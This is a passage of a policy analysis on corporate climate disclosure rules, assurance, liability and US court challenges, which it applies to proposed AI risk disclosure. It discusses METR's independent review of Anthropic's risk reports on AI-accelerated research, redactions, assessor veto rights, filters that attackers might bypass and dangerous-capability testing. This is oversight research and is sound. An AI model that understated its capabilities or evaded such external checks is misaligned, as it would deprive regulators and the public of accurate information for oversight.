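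Even the strictest of these counts treats very different rules as equal. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) gives the details as of 13 July. It lists all of these countries as having adopted the standards:

| Country | Who must report | From |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | Every business | 2027 |
| Bangladesh | Banks and finance companies | 2024 |
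| Japan | Companies on the Tokyo exchange's Prime Market worth at least 1 trillion yen | April 2026 |
| Jordan | Companies in the ASE20 share index | 2027 |
| Peru | Larger companies that no regulator supervises, which leaves out listed companies, banks and insurers | 2029 |

Peru's choice is especially odd for a standard written for investors, because it leaves out the companies whose shares the public can buy.

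The first reports from a newly covered company may also be thin. The FSB's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) lists what the ISSB lets companies do in their first year:

- report on climate only, and leave other sustainability risks until later;
- publish after their financial statements;
- omit figures for the previous year;
- omit Scope 3 emissions;
- keep their existing method of measuring emissions, if it differs from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

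These reliefs are reasonable for a company starting from nothing. But a bank that uses all of them will publish its report late and leave out the emissions of the businesses it lends to, which are usually most of its footprint. Many governments also delay outside assurance. Nigeria, for example, requires reports from 2028 but no assurance until 2032.

Governments can also reverse a decision to make reporting compulsory. Brazil was among 17 jurisdictions that the IFRS Foundation profiled in June 2025, and the foundation published profiles only where it considered a jurisdiction's approach final. A year later, before the first compulsory reports were due in 2027, Brazil's securities regulator switched to comply or explain. According to Deloitte, a listed company that chooses to report must continue for three years and pay for reasonable assurance, the stricter kind of outside check. Perhaps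 few companies will volunteer, because reporting commits them to three years of expense and explaining why they don't report costs almost nothing. Brazil's central bank still requires reports from larger financial institutions. Deloitte and S&P Global both still count Brazil as an adopter.

New Zealand is moving slowly towards the ISSB standards. In June 2026 its standard-setter proposed replacing the national standard with a version of IFRS S2, partly because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as one market. S&P Global reports that the new version would not become compulsory until 2033, while Deloitte gives 2028 for reporting and 2033 for assurance. The existing standard is already in force, so the delay mainly affects how easily investors can compare New Zealand companies with foreign ones.

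South Korea, by contrast, expanded its reporting requirement in July 2026. It lowered the asset threshold for the mandatory reporting that listed companies will begin in 2028 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion, according to S&P Global. Deloitte gives a threshold of 5 trillion won, which may refer to a later phase. The government lowered the threshold because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and it wanted companies to manage their energy risks better.

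Canada comes closest to a test of voluntary reporting. In December 2024 it issued national standards based on the ISSB's, but it has not required any company to use them. Two years later, a study by Canada's Institute for Sustainable Finance found that corporate reporting was "continuing to mature, but slowly", according to Sustainability Online's *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting around fewer frameworks, says ISF* (2026).

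### What AI companies would volunteer

Many AI companies would probably sign up to a voluntary framework, though signing up would show little about what they would publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris the following February, but several missed the deadline.

Descriptions of governance would probably spread furthest of the actual disclosures, because they take little effort to write and make the company look responsible. Partnership on AI's review found that 58% of companies already mentioned board discussion of AI. General lists of risks should spread too, because lawyers like to have warnings on record.

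The high figures for climate metrics are a poor guide to how AI developers would respond. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol dates from 2001, so companies had been counting emissions for years before the TCFD asked them to. AI has no metric with a similar history. Developers will volunteer numbers that help sales, such as coding test scores, but a voluntary framework probably wouldn't produce comparable figures on incidents or misuse.

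Voluntary reporting of tests for dangerous capabilities has the same problem as voluntary reporting of climate scenarios. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model could help make a biological weapon, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a danger or never ran the test. Careful developers might publish anyway, but the others could stay silent with little consequence.

A limited mandate could fix much of this by requiring each frontier developer to state, for every danger on a fixed list, whether and when it tested the model, and who has seen the results. Developers would not have to publish sensitive findings, but investors, insurers and regulators would know which companies had tested for each danger and could ask them what they found.

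The disclosures that companies are least likely to volunteer should be compulsory from the first day, because a requirement planned for later can be withdrawn. Brazil set a date for compulsory reporting, then withdrew the requirement before the first reports were due. The rest of an AI framework could start as voluntary, with a date for compulsory reporting written in from the start. The voluntary period should be shorter than it was for the TCFD. Nearly five years passed between its recommendations and the UK's legal duty to report, which is too long for AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

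## Checking whether the reports are true and specific

A company can comply with a compulsory disclosure rule and still give readers little useful information. Suppose a rule asks companies how they manage climate risk. One company writes that its managers regularly review climate matters and act where appropriate. Another writes that it moved two warehouses off a flood plain last year, at a cost of $12 million, and still has three there. Both answers comply, but the first is too vague for anyone to prove false. The second is much more useful if it is true, but an investor cannot know whether it is true without visiting the warehouses.

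A drafter therefore has to deal with both false and vague statements. Outside checks and lawsuits work mainly against false ones, and lawsuits may even encourage companies to be vague.

### Measuring vagueness

The best-known evidence of vagueness in climate reports comes from *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), in which Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke examined six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk, then used it to pick out the passages that belonged under each of the TCFD's four headings.

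The amount of this information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, and most of the increase was on governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote particularly little about strategy or metrics, which investors need most. The researchers concluded that support for the TCFD was mostly "cheap talk", and suspected that many supporters had only rearranged what they already published. This is compatible with Hejrani's finding that supporters increased their disclosure more than other companies did, since the other companies' increases may have been even smaller.

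The same four researchers measured vagueness directly in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (2024). They used 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in developed countries. ClimateBERT found each company's climate commitments and actions, then classed each one as specific or vague. *Climate-Eval* (2025), which collects tests for such models, quotes the definition: a specific passage contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". A promise to cut emissions by 30% by 2030 would be specific, and a commitment to a greener future would be vague. Each report then received a score:

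*cheap talk index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments*

A company with 20 commitments, 8 of them vague, scores 0.4. The index measures how specific a company's commitments are, not whether they are honest or ambitious. A company whose only commitment was trivial but specific, such as replacing 40 light bulbs by June, would score zero, the best possible score.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, while vague commitments increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones. They also compared companies involved in three climate initiatives with other companies. Bingler and colleagues' slides for a working version of the paper give these estimates:

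- *TCFD supporters.* The vague share of their commitments was about 3.5 to 4 percentage points higher. The gap was smaller after 2017, and the basic version of the test could not distinguish it from chance.
- *Targets of Climate Action 100+*, a group of investors that presses large emitters directly. Their vague share was about 3.5 to 6.5 points lower.
- *Companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative*, which checks targets against climate science. Their vague share was not significantly different.

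As in Hejrani's study, companies chose whether to support the TCFD, and supporters may have been vaguer anyway. Investors also chose which companies to press, and may have picked ones that already had good data. Still, the result for Climate Action 100+ makes sense, because it is harder to give a vague answer when a large shareholder can ask a follow-up question.

### Vague companies and their emissions

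The working version of this research compared the vagueness of each company's commitments with the change in its emissions in the same year, so it doesn't show that vague companies go on to pollute more, as people often claim when citing it. It found no significant relationship over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer commitments did have larger increases in total emissions, which include Scope 3. For Scope 1 and 2 emissions alone, the relationship was significant in only one of two versions of the test. The strongest result therefore relies on Scope 3 figures, which are often rough estimates and less reliable than the Scope 1 and 2 figures.

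A rise in emissions does not prove that a company broke a promise. A cement maker might promise to emit less per tonne of cement, keep its promise, and still emit more because it sold more cement. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026), which studies climate language in companies' calls with investors, similarly treats heavy climate talk combined with rising emissions as a reason to investigate further, not as a measure of how far a company fell short of a specific promise.

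The survey *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) cites other studies that find large emitters write more about climate change than small ones do. Some large emitters may be trying to repair their image, and the survey cites evidence that companies with bad press tend to make vaguer commitments. But large emitters also have more to report.

Researchers have had less time to study reports under the CSRD and the ISSB standards. EFRAG reviewed 656 of the first CSRD reports in 2025 and found that just over half disclosed a climate transition plan, but those plans may still be vague. Evidence from the financial statements of EU companies is more encouraging. Climate disclosures in these audited statements match a company's actual exposure to climate risk more closely than the largely voluntary disclosures elsewhere, and seem to displace some of the empty talk. France, which has required detailed climate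 reporting from large financial institutions since 2016, also gives some reason for optimism. Bingler and colleagues found that by 2020 French companies disclosed much more than others, especially on strategy and metrics.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

One remedy is assurance, in which an outside practitioner, usually an accounting firm, checks the report and publishes a conclusion. There are two levels of assurance.

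| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Asks staff how they produced the figures and looks for numbers that seem odd | Also tests the company's internal controls and traces samples back to original records |
| Conclusion | "We found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong" | "In our opinion, the report is materially correct" |
| Common use | Sustainability reports | Annual accounts |

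The bakery in the earlier emissions example reported 10,000 litres of diesel. Suppose its mileage log shows that four vans drove 100,000 kilometres. At 10 litres per 100 kilometres, the figures match, and a practitioner giving limited assurance would probably stop there. But the bakery has a fifth van, whose driver pays for fuel with a separate card, and staff left it out of both records. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance might compare the fuel records with the bakery's bank payments and find another 2,500 litres, which would mean the bakery had understated its diesel emissions by 20%.

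An emissions figure suits this kind of check because it describes past activity that left records. An assurer can recalculate it, check the emission factors and ask whether any sites are missing. Scope 3 emissions are harder to check because many of the records belong to other companies.

An assurer can't check a forecast against receipts. The cement maker in the scenario example could more than double its estimated profit under strict climate policy just by assuming that it could pass on 90% of its extra costs to customers instead of half. An assurer can check the arithmetic, compare the assumption with what happened when costs rose in the past, and confirm that managers used the same assumption in their own budget. But both assumptions might pass these checks, and the assurer cannot know what the carbon price will be in 2035.

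Assurance also does little to prevent vague reporting. If a company writes that its board regularly considers climate change, an assurer can look at the minutes, find two brief discussions and have no grounds to object. The rule has to require specifics, such as how many meetings covered climate change and what the board decided.

The CSRD required limited assurance starting with the first reports, and the EU planned to move to reasonable assurance later if a study found this feasible. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) confirms that Article 1(3) of the 2026 directive drops this plan and gives the European Commission until 1 July 2027, instead of 1 October 2026, to adopt a standard for limited assurance. The first companies will therefore have reported for several years before the EU has a common standard for checking their reports.

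Dropping reasonable assurance, the stricter check, will save companies money. Requiring it for every Scope 3 estimate would have been expensive and perhaps impossible. But the EU could have kept it for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, for which records exist. An AI rule should set the level of assurance separately for each type of disclosure.

### Liability and safe harbours

Lawmakers can also make companies pay for false statements. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of a material fact, though they usually have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. The law is stricter about the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. If that document contains a material falsehood, investors can recover losses from the company without proving fault.

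Critics object that liability makes companies vaguer. If a company promises to cut emissions by 30%, its opponents can cite that number in court. US courts often dismiss vague language, such as a promise of a greener future, as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on, so a careful lawyer will prefer the vague promise.

AI disclosures give this objection some support. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings from more than 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, but many of the statements were generic or didn't detail what the company was doing about it. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Adding a bland warning about AI is the safe choice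 for companies, because they face lawsuits over what they leave out of these filings as well as what they put in.

The EU financial statements suggest that liability doesn't have to make disclosures vague. Companies also face legal consequences for errors in their accounts, yet their climate disclosures there are relatively informative, probably because accounting rules require more specific information. A company asked to list its significant risks can choose how precise to be, but one asked how much it wrote off the value of its coal plants has to give an amount. Liability probably does encourage vague answers to open-ended questions, which is a reason to ask more specific ones.

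The objection is stronger for forecasts, because an honest forecast can turn out to be wrong. The usual response is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects certain statements from lawsuits. Since 1995, US law has protected a company from private suits over forward-looking statements if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. The SEC climate rule would have applied similar protection to scenario analysis. Australia has a temporary safe harbour. For the first three years of compulsory climate reporting, which began in 2025, only the regulator can bring civil claims over statements about Scope 3 emissions, scenario analysis and transition plans.

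A drawback of a safe harbour is that companies may present facts as forecasts. For example, a developer whose safeguards failed in 8% of tests would much rather publish the forecast "we expect our safeguards to be effective" than the test result. An AI rule should protect such a forecast only if the company also publishes the test results behind it. The rule could also require companies to report each year how the previous year's forecasts turned out.

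The American safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic cannot rely on it for the forecasts in the documents for its planned share sale. Those documents may make its lawyers more cautious than any voluntary safety report would.

### What an assurer needs to check AI claims

Some of a developer's claims about its AI can be checked only with access to the model, and others only with internal data that the developer would prefer to keep secret. The statements below are invented examples.

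| Developer's statement | What an assurer could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| We tested the model for biological weapons risk before release | Test logs, dates and the version tested | Whether the test was a good one |
| The model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks | The score, by running the same test on the same model | Whether better tools or more attempts would raise it |
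| Our filters block 99% of dangerous requests | The rate for a sample of requests | Whether attackers will find a way round the filters |
| Our next model will stay below our danger threshold | The reasoning, and the record of past forecasts | Whether the forecast is right |

An accounting firm could do most of the checking for the first statement. Checking the others takes people who know how to test AI models, and nobody could give reasonable assurance on the last.

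### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has made the most thorough attempt so far to check AI risk disclosures. It has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. One question in these reports is how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone outside is ready.

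In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this question. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic used as part of its evidence showed little because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

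In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also conceded there that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

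The public sentence may well have been true, and it was specific enough that a classifier like ClimateBERT might have given it a good score. It still understated the acceleration, because readers could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2 or 1.97. Only someone with the private figures could have noticed. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of its rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

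METR published this review on 5 November together with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on the assessment. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

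Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. An index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. This wide range probably describes the state of knowledge accurately, and it is more useful than an unqualified statement that the speed-up is less than two. In emissions assurance, reporting a range that wide would be an admission of failure.

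Readers cannot check much of METR's work. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

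Financial auditors also keep most of what they see confidential, so secrecy alone does not make METR's work worthless. But investors trust auditors partly because a public body inspects their files and can punish poor work. Nobody has that role for AI evaluators. A regulator with the legal power to read the unredacted report could take it on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the unredacted report.

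Anthropic changed its disclosure five days after METR published its report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing as stating that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings and the strict liability for such filings both gave Anthropic reasons to be candid, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

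Anthropic also tried a much cheaper check on the August report. It gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and used it to check the draft for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The review took 24 minutes and began with a note about the model's conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This kind of check could help catch errors before publication, but a company's own product cannot provide independent assurance.

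### Who controls what the assessors publish

An outsider's access is less useful to the public if the company can suppress the findings. Until recently, Anthropic's terms allowed this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but readers who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company has blocked others. Anthropic's newer terms, also announced in October, give METR's staff much wider access and let the company redact some information but not veto a report.

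OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a model takes three months to build its successor, a finding delayed by four months would describe a model that the company has already replaced.

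These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies chose their assessors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary but could extend outside checks to more of the industry. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

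Cost should not prevent serious checking. METR's assessment took a small team about 27 person-weeks, which is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic. People with the necessary skills are scarcer than money, so the first auditors should concentrate on the few claims that matter most. For each claim, the auditor should have the right to see the private evidence and to state publicly, without the company's approval, whether the published version fairly represents that evidence.

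## Finding legal authority: the SEC rule and California's laws in court

An auditor has such rights only if a law grants them, and American courts can strike down a disclosure law for two main reasons. The first is that a federal agency such as the SEC can require only what Congress has authorised, and opponents of the SEC climate rule relied mostly on this argument. The second is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits any government's power to make a company publish statements. Opponents of California's climate laws have had some success with this argument.

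### How the SEC rule stalled

The SEC's proposal of 21 March 2022 asked for much more than the rule it adopted two years later.

| Subject | 2022 proposal | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | All public companies | Larger companies, where material |
| Scope 3 emissions | All but smaller companies, if material or part of a company target | Dropped |
| Board | Oversight of climate risk, and any director's expertise in it | Oversight only |
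| Financial statements | Climate effects on each line, above a 1% threshold | Costs and losses from severe weather, above set thresholds |
| Reasonable assurance of emissions | Large and mid-sized companies, after some years | The largest companies only, after some years |

The rest of the final rule followed the TCFD's headings and required a company to disclose any internal carbon price that was material to it. Board oversight was one of the few items with no materiality test.

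These cuts answered some of the objections. In 2022, the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses inside the federal government, had asked the SEC to reconsider how much Scope 3 reporting it wanted (*SEC's Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). But other commenters had argued that the SEC could not adopt such a rule at all, so no cuts would satisfy them.

The SEC faced lawsuits from both sides over its rule, as Dewey (2026) explains in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, an analysis for Harvard's environmental law programme. Republican state attorneys general, companies and industry groups argued that the SEC had exceeded its powers, violated the First Amendment and broken the procedural rules for making regulations. Environmental groups argued that the rule did too little to protect investors. A judicial panel consolidated all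 nine petitions as *Iowa v. SEC* in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided the case.

The court never decided whether the SEC had the authority to issue the rule. On 27 March 2025, after a change of president, the SEC's commissioners voted to stop defending it. In July the SEC told the judges that it did not intend to reconsider the rule and asked them to decide the case. It may have hoped for a ruling that it lacked authority, which a future SEC would find much harder to undo than a withdrawal. The judges declined, and on 12 September they put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule, with public notice and comment, or resumed defending it.

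On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, and the proposal is still pending. Public pension managers were among those who objected, because the rule would have given them information they cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

The history of the SEC's climate rule is good evidence that opponents can delay such a rule until an election changes the agency's position. It is not evidence that the rule was illegal, because no court has ruled on whether the SEC had the authority to adopt it.

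### What Congress let the SEC require

The SEC now argues that it was. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Congress listed what companies must disclose, and every item concerns the company's business or finances.
2. The SEC can add only items comparable to those on the list.
3. The climate rule's items are not comparable.
4. The SEC therefore had no power to adopt it.

The first premise is fairly safe. The Securities Act of 1933, which covers companies offering securities to the public, lists 32 items in its Schedule A, including the company's business, capital structure, directors' pay, material contracts and a detailed balance sheet. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers companies whose securities already trade, has a similar list of 12 categories.

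Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The 1933 act lets the SEC require "such other information" as is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC now takes "necessary" to mean that no existing rule leads companies to disclose the information, and "appropriate" to mean that the information resembles what Congress listed. It also cites court decisions holding that "public interest" in a statute takes its meaning from the statute's purpose and is not a licence to promote the general welfare. Without such limits, it argues, the SEC could demand disclosure on any subject some investors found interesting.

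Dewey replies that "such other information" is an open-ended grant of authority. The SEC bases its comparability test on the phrase "of comparable character", which comes from a provision of the 1934 act about replacing listed items that do not apply to a class of company. The 1933 act's power to add items does not include that phrase. The SEC's argument therefore looks weaker for the documents a company files before selling shares, and stronger for annual reports, because the 1934 act gives the SEC no equally broad power to add items.

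The worry about limits is reasonable, but a materiality test would also set a limit, and the 2024 rule used one for most items. The SEC answers that a company has to measure its emissions before it can know whether they are material, so the test saves the company little work.

Dewey also relies on the SEC's past rules. The SEC added rules on risk factors in the 1960s, environmental matters in the 1970s, management's discussion of results in the 1980s and executives' stock pay in the 1990s, and Dewey finds no direct counterpart to any of these in Schedule A. The stock pay example is weak, since Schedule A does cover directors' and officers' pay. Risk factors are a better example because, for about sixty years, companies have described risks that Congress never listed, though the SEC could answer that those descriptions concern the business.

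The third premise fits some parts of the rule better than others. The SEC can plausibly say that emissions figures and an internal carbon price are unlike anything in Schedule A, because many companies do not use them to run their business. This is much harder to say of the cost of repairing a factory after a hurricane, which already affects the accounts. The SEC wants to withdraw both kinds of requirement because, it says, the parts of the rule make little sense without one another, although in 2024 it said it intended them to operate independently. Dewey thinks that failing to consider keeping some of the rule could itself make the rescission vulnerable in court.

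The SEC adds that the rule would have pushed companies to build management systems for one kind of risk, and that corporate governance is up to the states. Commissioner Peirce made a similar objection to the proposed AI disclosures on board oversight. Yet the SEC's cybersecurity rules also require companies to describe how they manage a single kind of risk. If the SEC's new reading of its authority is right, it is hard to see how those rules are lawful, and the AI Disclosures Project's plan to copy them for AI would also be in doubt.

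### Fifty years of environmental disclosure

In 2024 the SEC defended its climate disclosure rule by pointing out that it had required environmental disclosures for half a century, but in 2026 it concluded that the same history counts against the rule.

The SEC's early environmental disclosure rules followed a specific instruction in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which told federal agencies to consider the environment in their decisions. In 1975 the SEC concluded that it generally could not require disclosure "for the sole purpose of promoting social goals" unrelated to the securities laws. It settled for narrow rules that required companies to report any material effect of complying with environmental regulation on their capital spending, earnings or competitive position. The rules did not cover environmental strategy or board oversight.

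In 2010 the SEC explained in guidance that its existing disclosure requirements, such as those on legal proceedings, risk factors and known trends, could already require a company to discuss climate change. The guidance added no new duty. The SEC asked for views on broader sustainability disclosures in 2016, and in 2020 it chose not to expand its environmental rules much.

This record gives the SEC's present case only limited support. The 1975 statement was about disclosure for purely social purposes, whereas the 2024 rule rested on the needs of investors, many of whom had asked for the information. Someone who thinks investors wanted it can agree with the 1975 statement and still think the climate rule lawful. The record does show that the SEC had never before tried anything so broad on the subject, which matters for the SEC's last argument.

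### The major questions doctrine

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of "vast economic and political significance", a rule courts call the major questions doctrine. Courts are more likely to apply it when an agency claims a power it has not used before or acts outside its expertise.

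The SEC now argues that its climate rule had all these features. The agency had never adopted such a broad environmental rule, it lacks expertise in climate science, and Congress had considered climate disclosure bills without passing them. Congress had also assigned the Environmental Protection Agency to collect emissions reports from large polluters.

One reply is that the SEC's rule, unlike the one in *West Virginia*, would not have told anyone how to generate electricity. A power company could have burned as much coal as before, as long as it reported the material facts. The SEC counters that the rule's detail would have changed how companies were managed. Dewey argues instead that the major questions doctrine is a tool for courts interpreting statutes, and that an agency should not use it to guess how a judge would rule. Dewey also warns that under the SEC's approach, any disclosure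 rule about a systemic risk could count as a major question.

An SEC rule on AI risk would be an obvious candidate for a major-questions challenge, because AI is economically important and politically contested, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and the SEC's expertise is in securities. A narrow rule would be more likely to survive than a broad one. It could ask companies how much of their revenue depends on an outside AI model, or what an AI failure cost them, which is close to what Schedule A already covers. Asking a developer whether its model could help someone build a weapon would be harder to justify on that basis, unless the answer threatened the company's finances.

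None of this binds a future SEC or the courts. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, whether that is the SEC's narrow reading or a broader one adopted later. The reliable way to authorize an AI disclosure rule is a statute that expressly names the required disclosures.

### When a government can make a company speak

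Congress has given such an instruction before, and a court still found that part of the resulting rule violated the First Amendment. How hard it is for a government to defend a compelled statement depends on how the court classifies the speech.

| Standard | Kind of speech | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about what the company sells | The requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
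| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and no less restrictive measure would work |

The easiest of these to meet comes from a dispute over a lawyer's newspaper advertisement. Philip Zauderer offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The advertisement did not mention that those clients might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined Zauderer for the omission, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech largely because customers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has little right to withhold relevant facts.

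In 2018, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made some pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. It reasoned that the notices were not about the centres' own services and that the subject was controversial.

The conflict-minerals case is the closest precedent for disclosure to investors. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to write a rule for companies whose products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold, because armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo were funding themselves by selling these metals. Companies had to investigate where their minerals came from. If they could not rule out a link to these groups, they had to state in a report to the SEC and on their own website that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

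A manufacturers' association sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down that statement by two votes to one in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). The court held that *Zauderer* applied to advertising and product labels, not to this kind of report. It also found no evidence that the statement would reduce the violence. It did not consider the phrase neutral, because the phrase suggested that a manufacturer shared moral responsibility for a war. The dissenting judge thought a company could report a fact in words Congress had defined and add any explanation it liked.

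The court left the rest of the rule in place, including the duty to investigate and file a report. An AI rule that required a label could run into the same difficulty. A developer might have to publish its model's score on a weapons test but still have a good case against a law that made it call the model "not found to be safe".

### California's two climate laws

State legislatures do not need Congress to delegate power to them, so California could avoid the delegation argument raised against the SEC. In October 2023 it adopted two climate disclosure laws that cover both public and private companies doing business in the state.

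- *SB 253* makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027.
- *SB 261* makes companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. California based it on the TCFD's recommendations.

The court estimated that SB 253 covers 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

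The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's two climate disclosure laws in 2024. In its *Opening Brief* (2025), the Chamber argued that neither law regulates commercial speech and that both should face strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the Chamber thought that California wanted to "embarrass" companies into following its climate policies and that investors' curiosity does not justify compelling anyone to speak.

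The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2025) supports California. It argues that the laws add facts to the market, and that *Zauderer* gives governments the most freedom when they do this. It treats SB 261 as uncontroversial because a company can describe its exposure to fires and floods without giving an opinion on climate change. Many large companies had also been publishing such reports voluntarily.

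A trial judge in Los Angeles refused to block either law in August 2025. Three months later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended SB 261 during the appeal without giving reasons. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) reports that when the judges heard the case in January 2026, they asked less about climate policy than about where to draw a line between standard data and narratives that depend on judgment.

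### The Ninth Circuit's line

The court made that distinction on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called the result a partial victory for the business groups.

*Scope 1 and 2 emissions.* The majority treated reports of these emissions as commercial speech, since they contain facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. It compared them to product warnings, because high emissions may be a sign of lower returns. No company had to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy. The reporting requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court did not have to decide whether the easier *Zauderer* standard applied.

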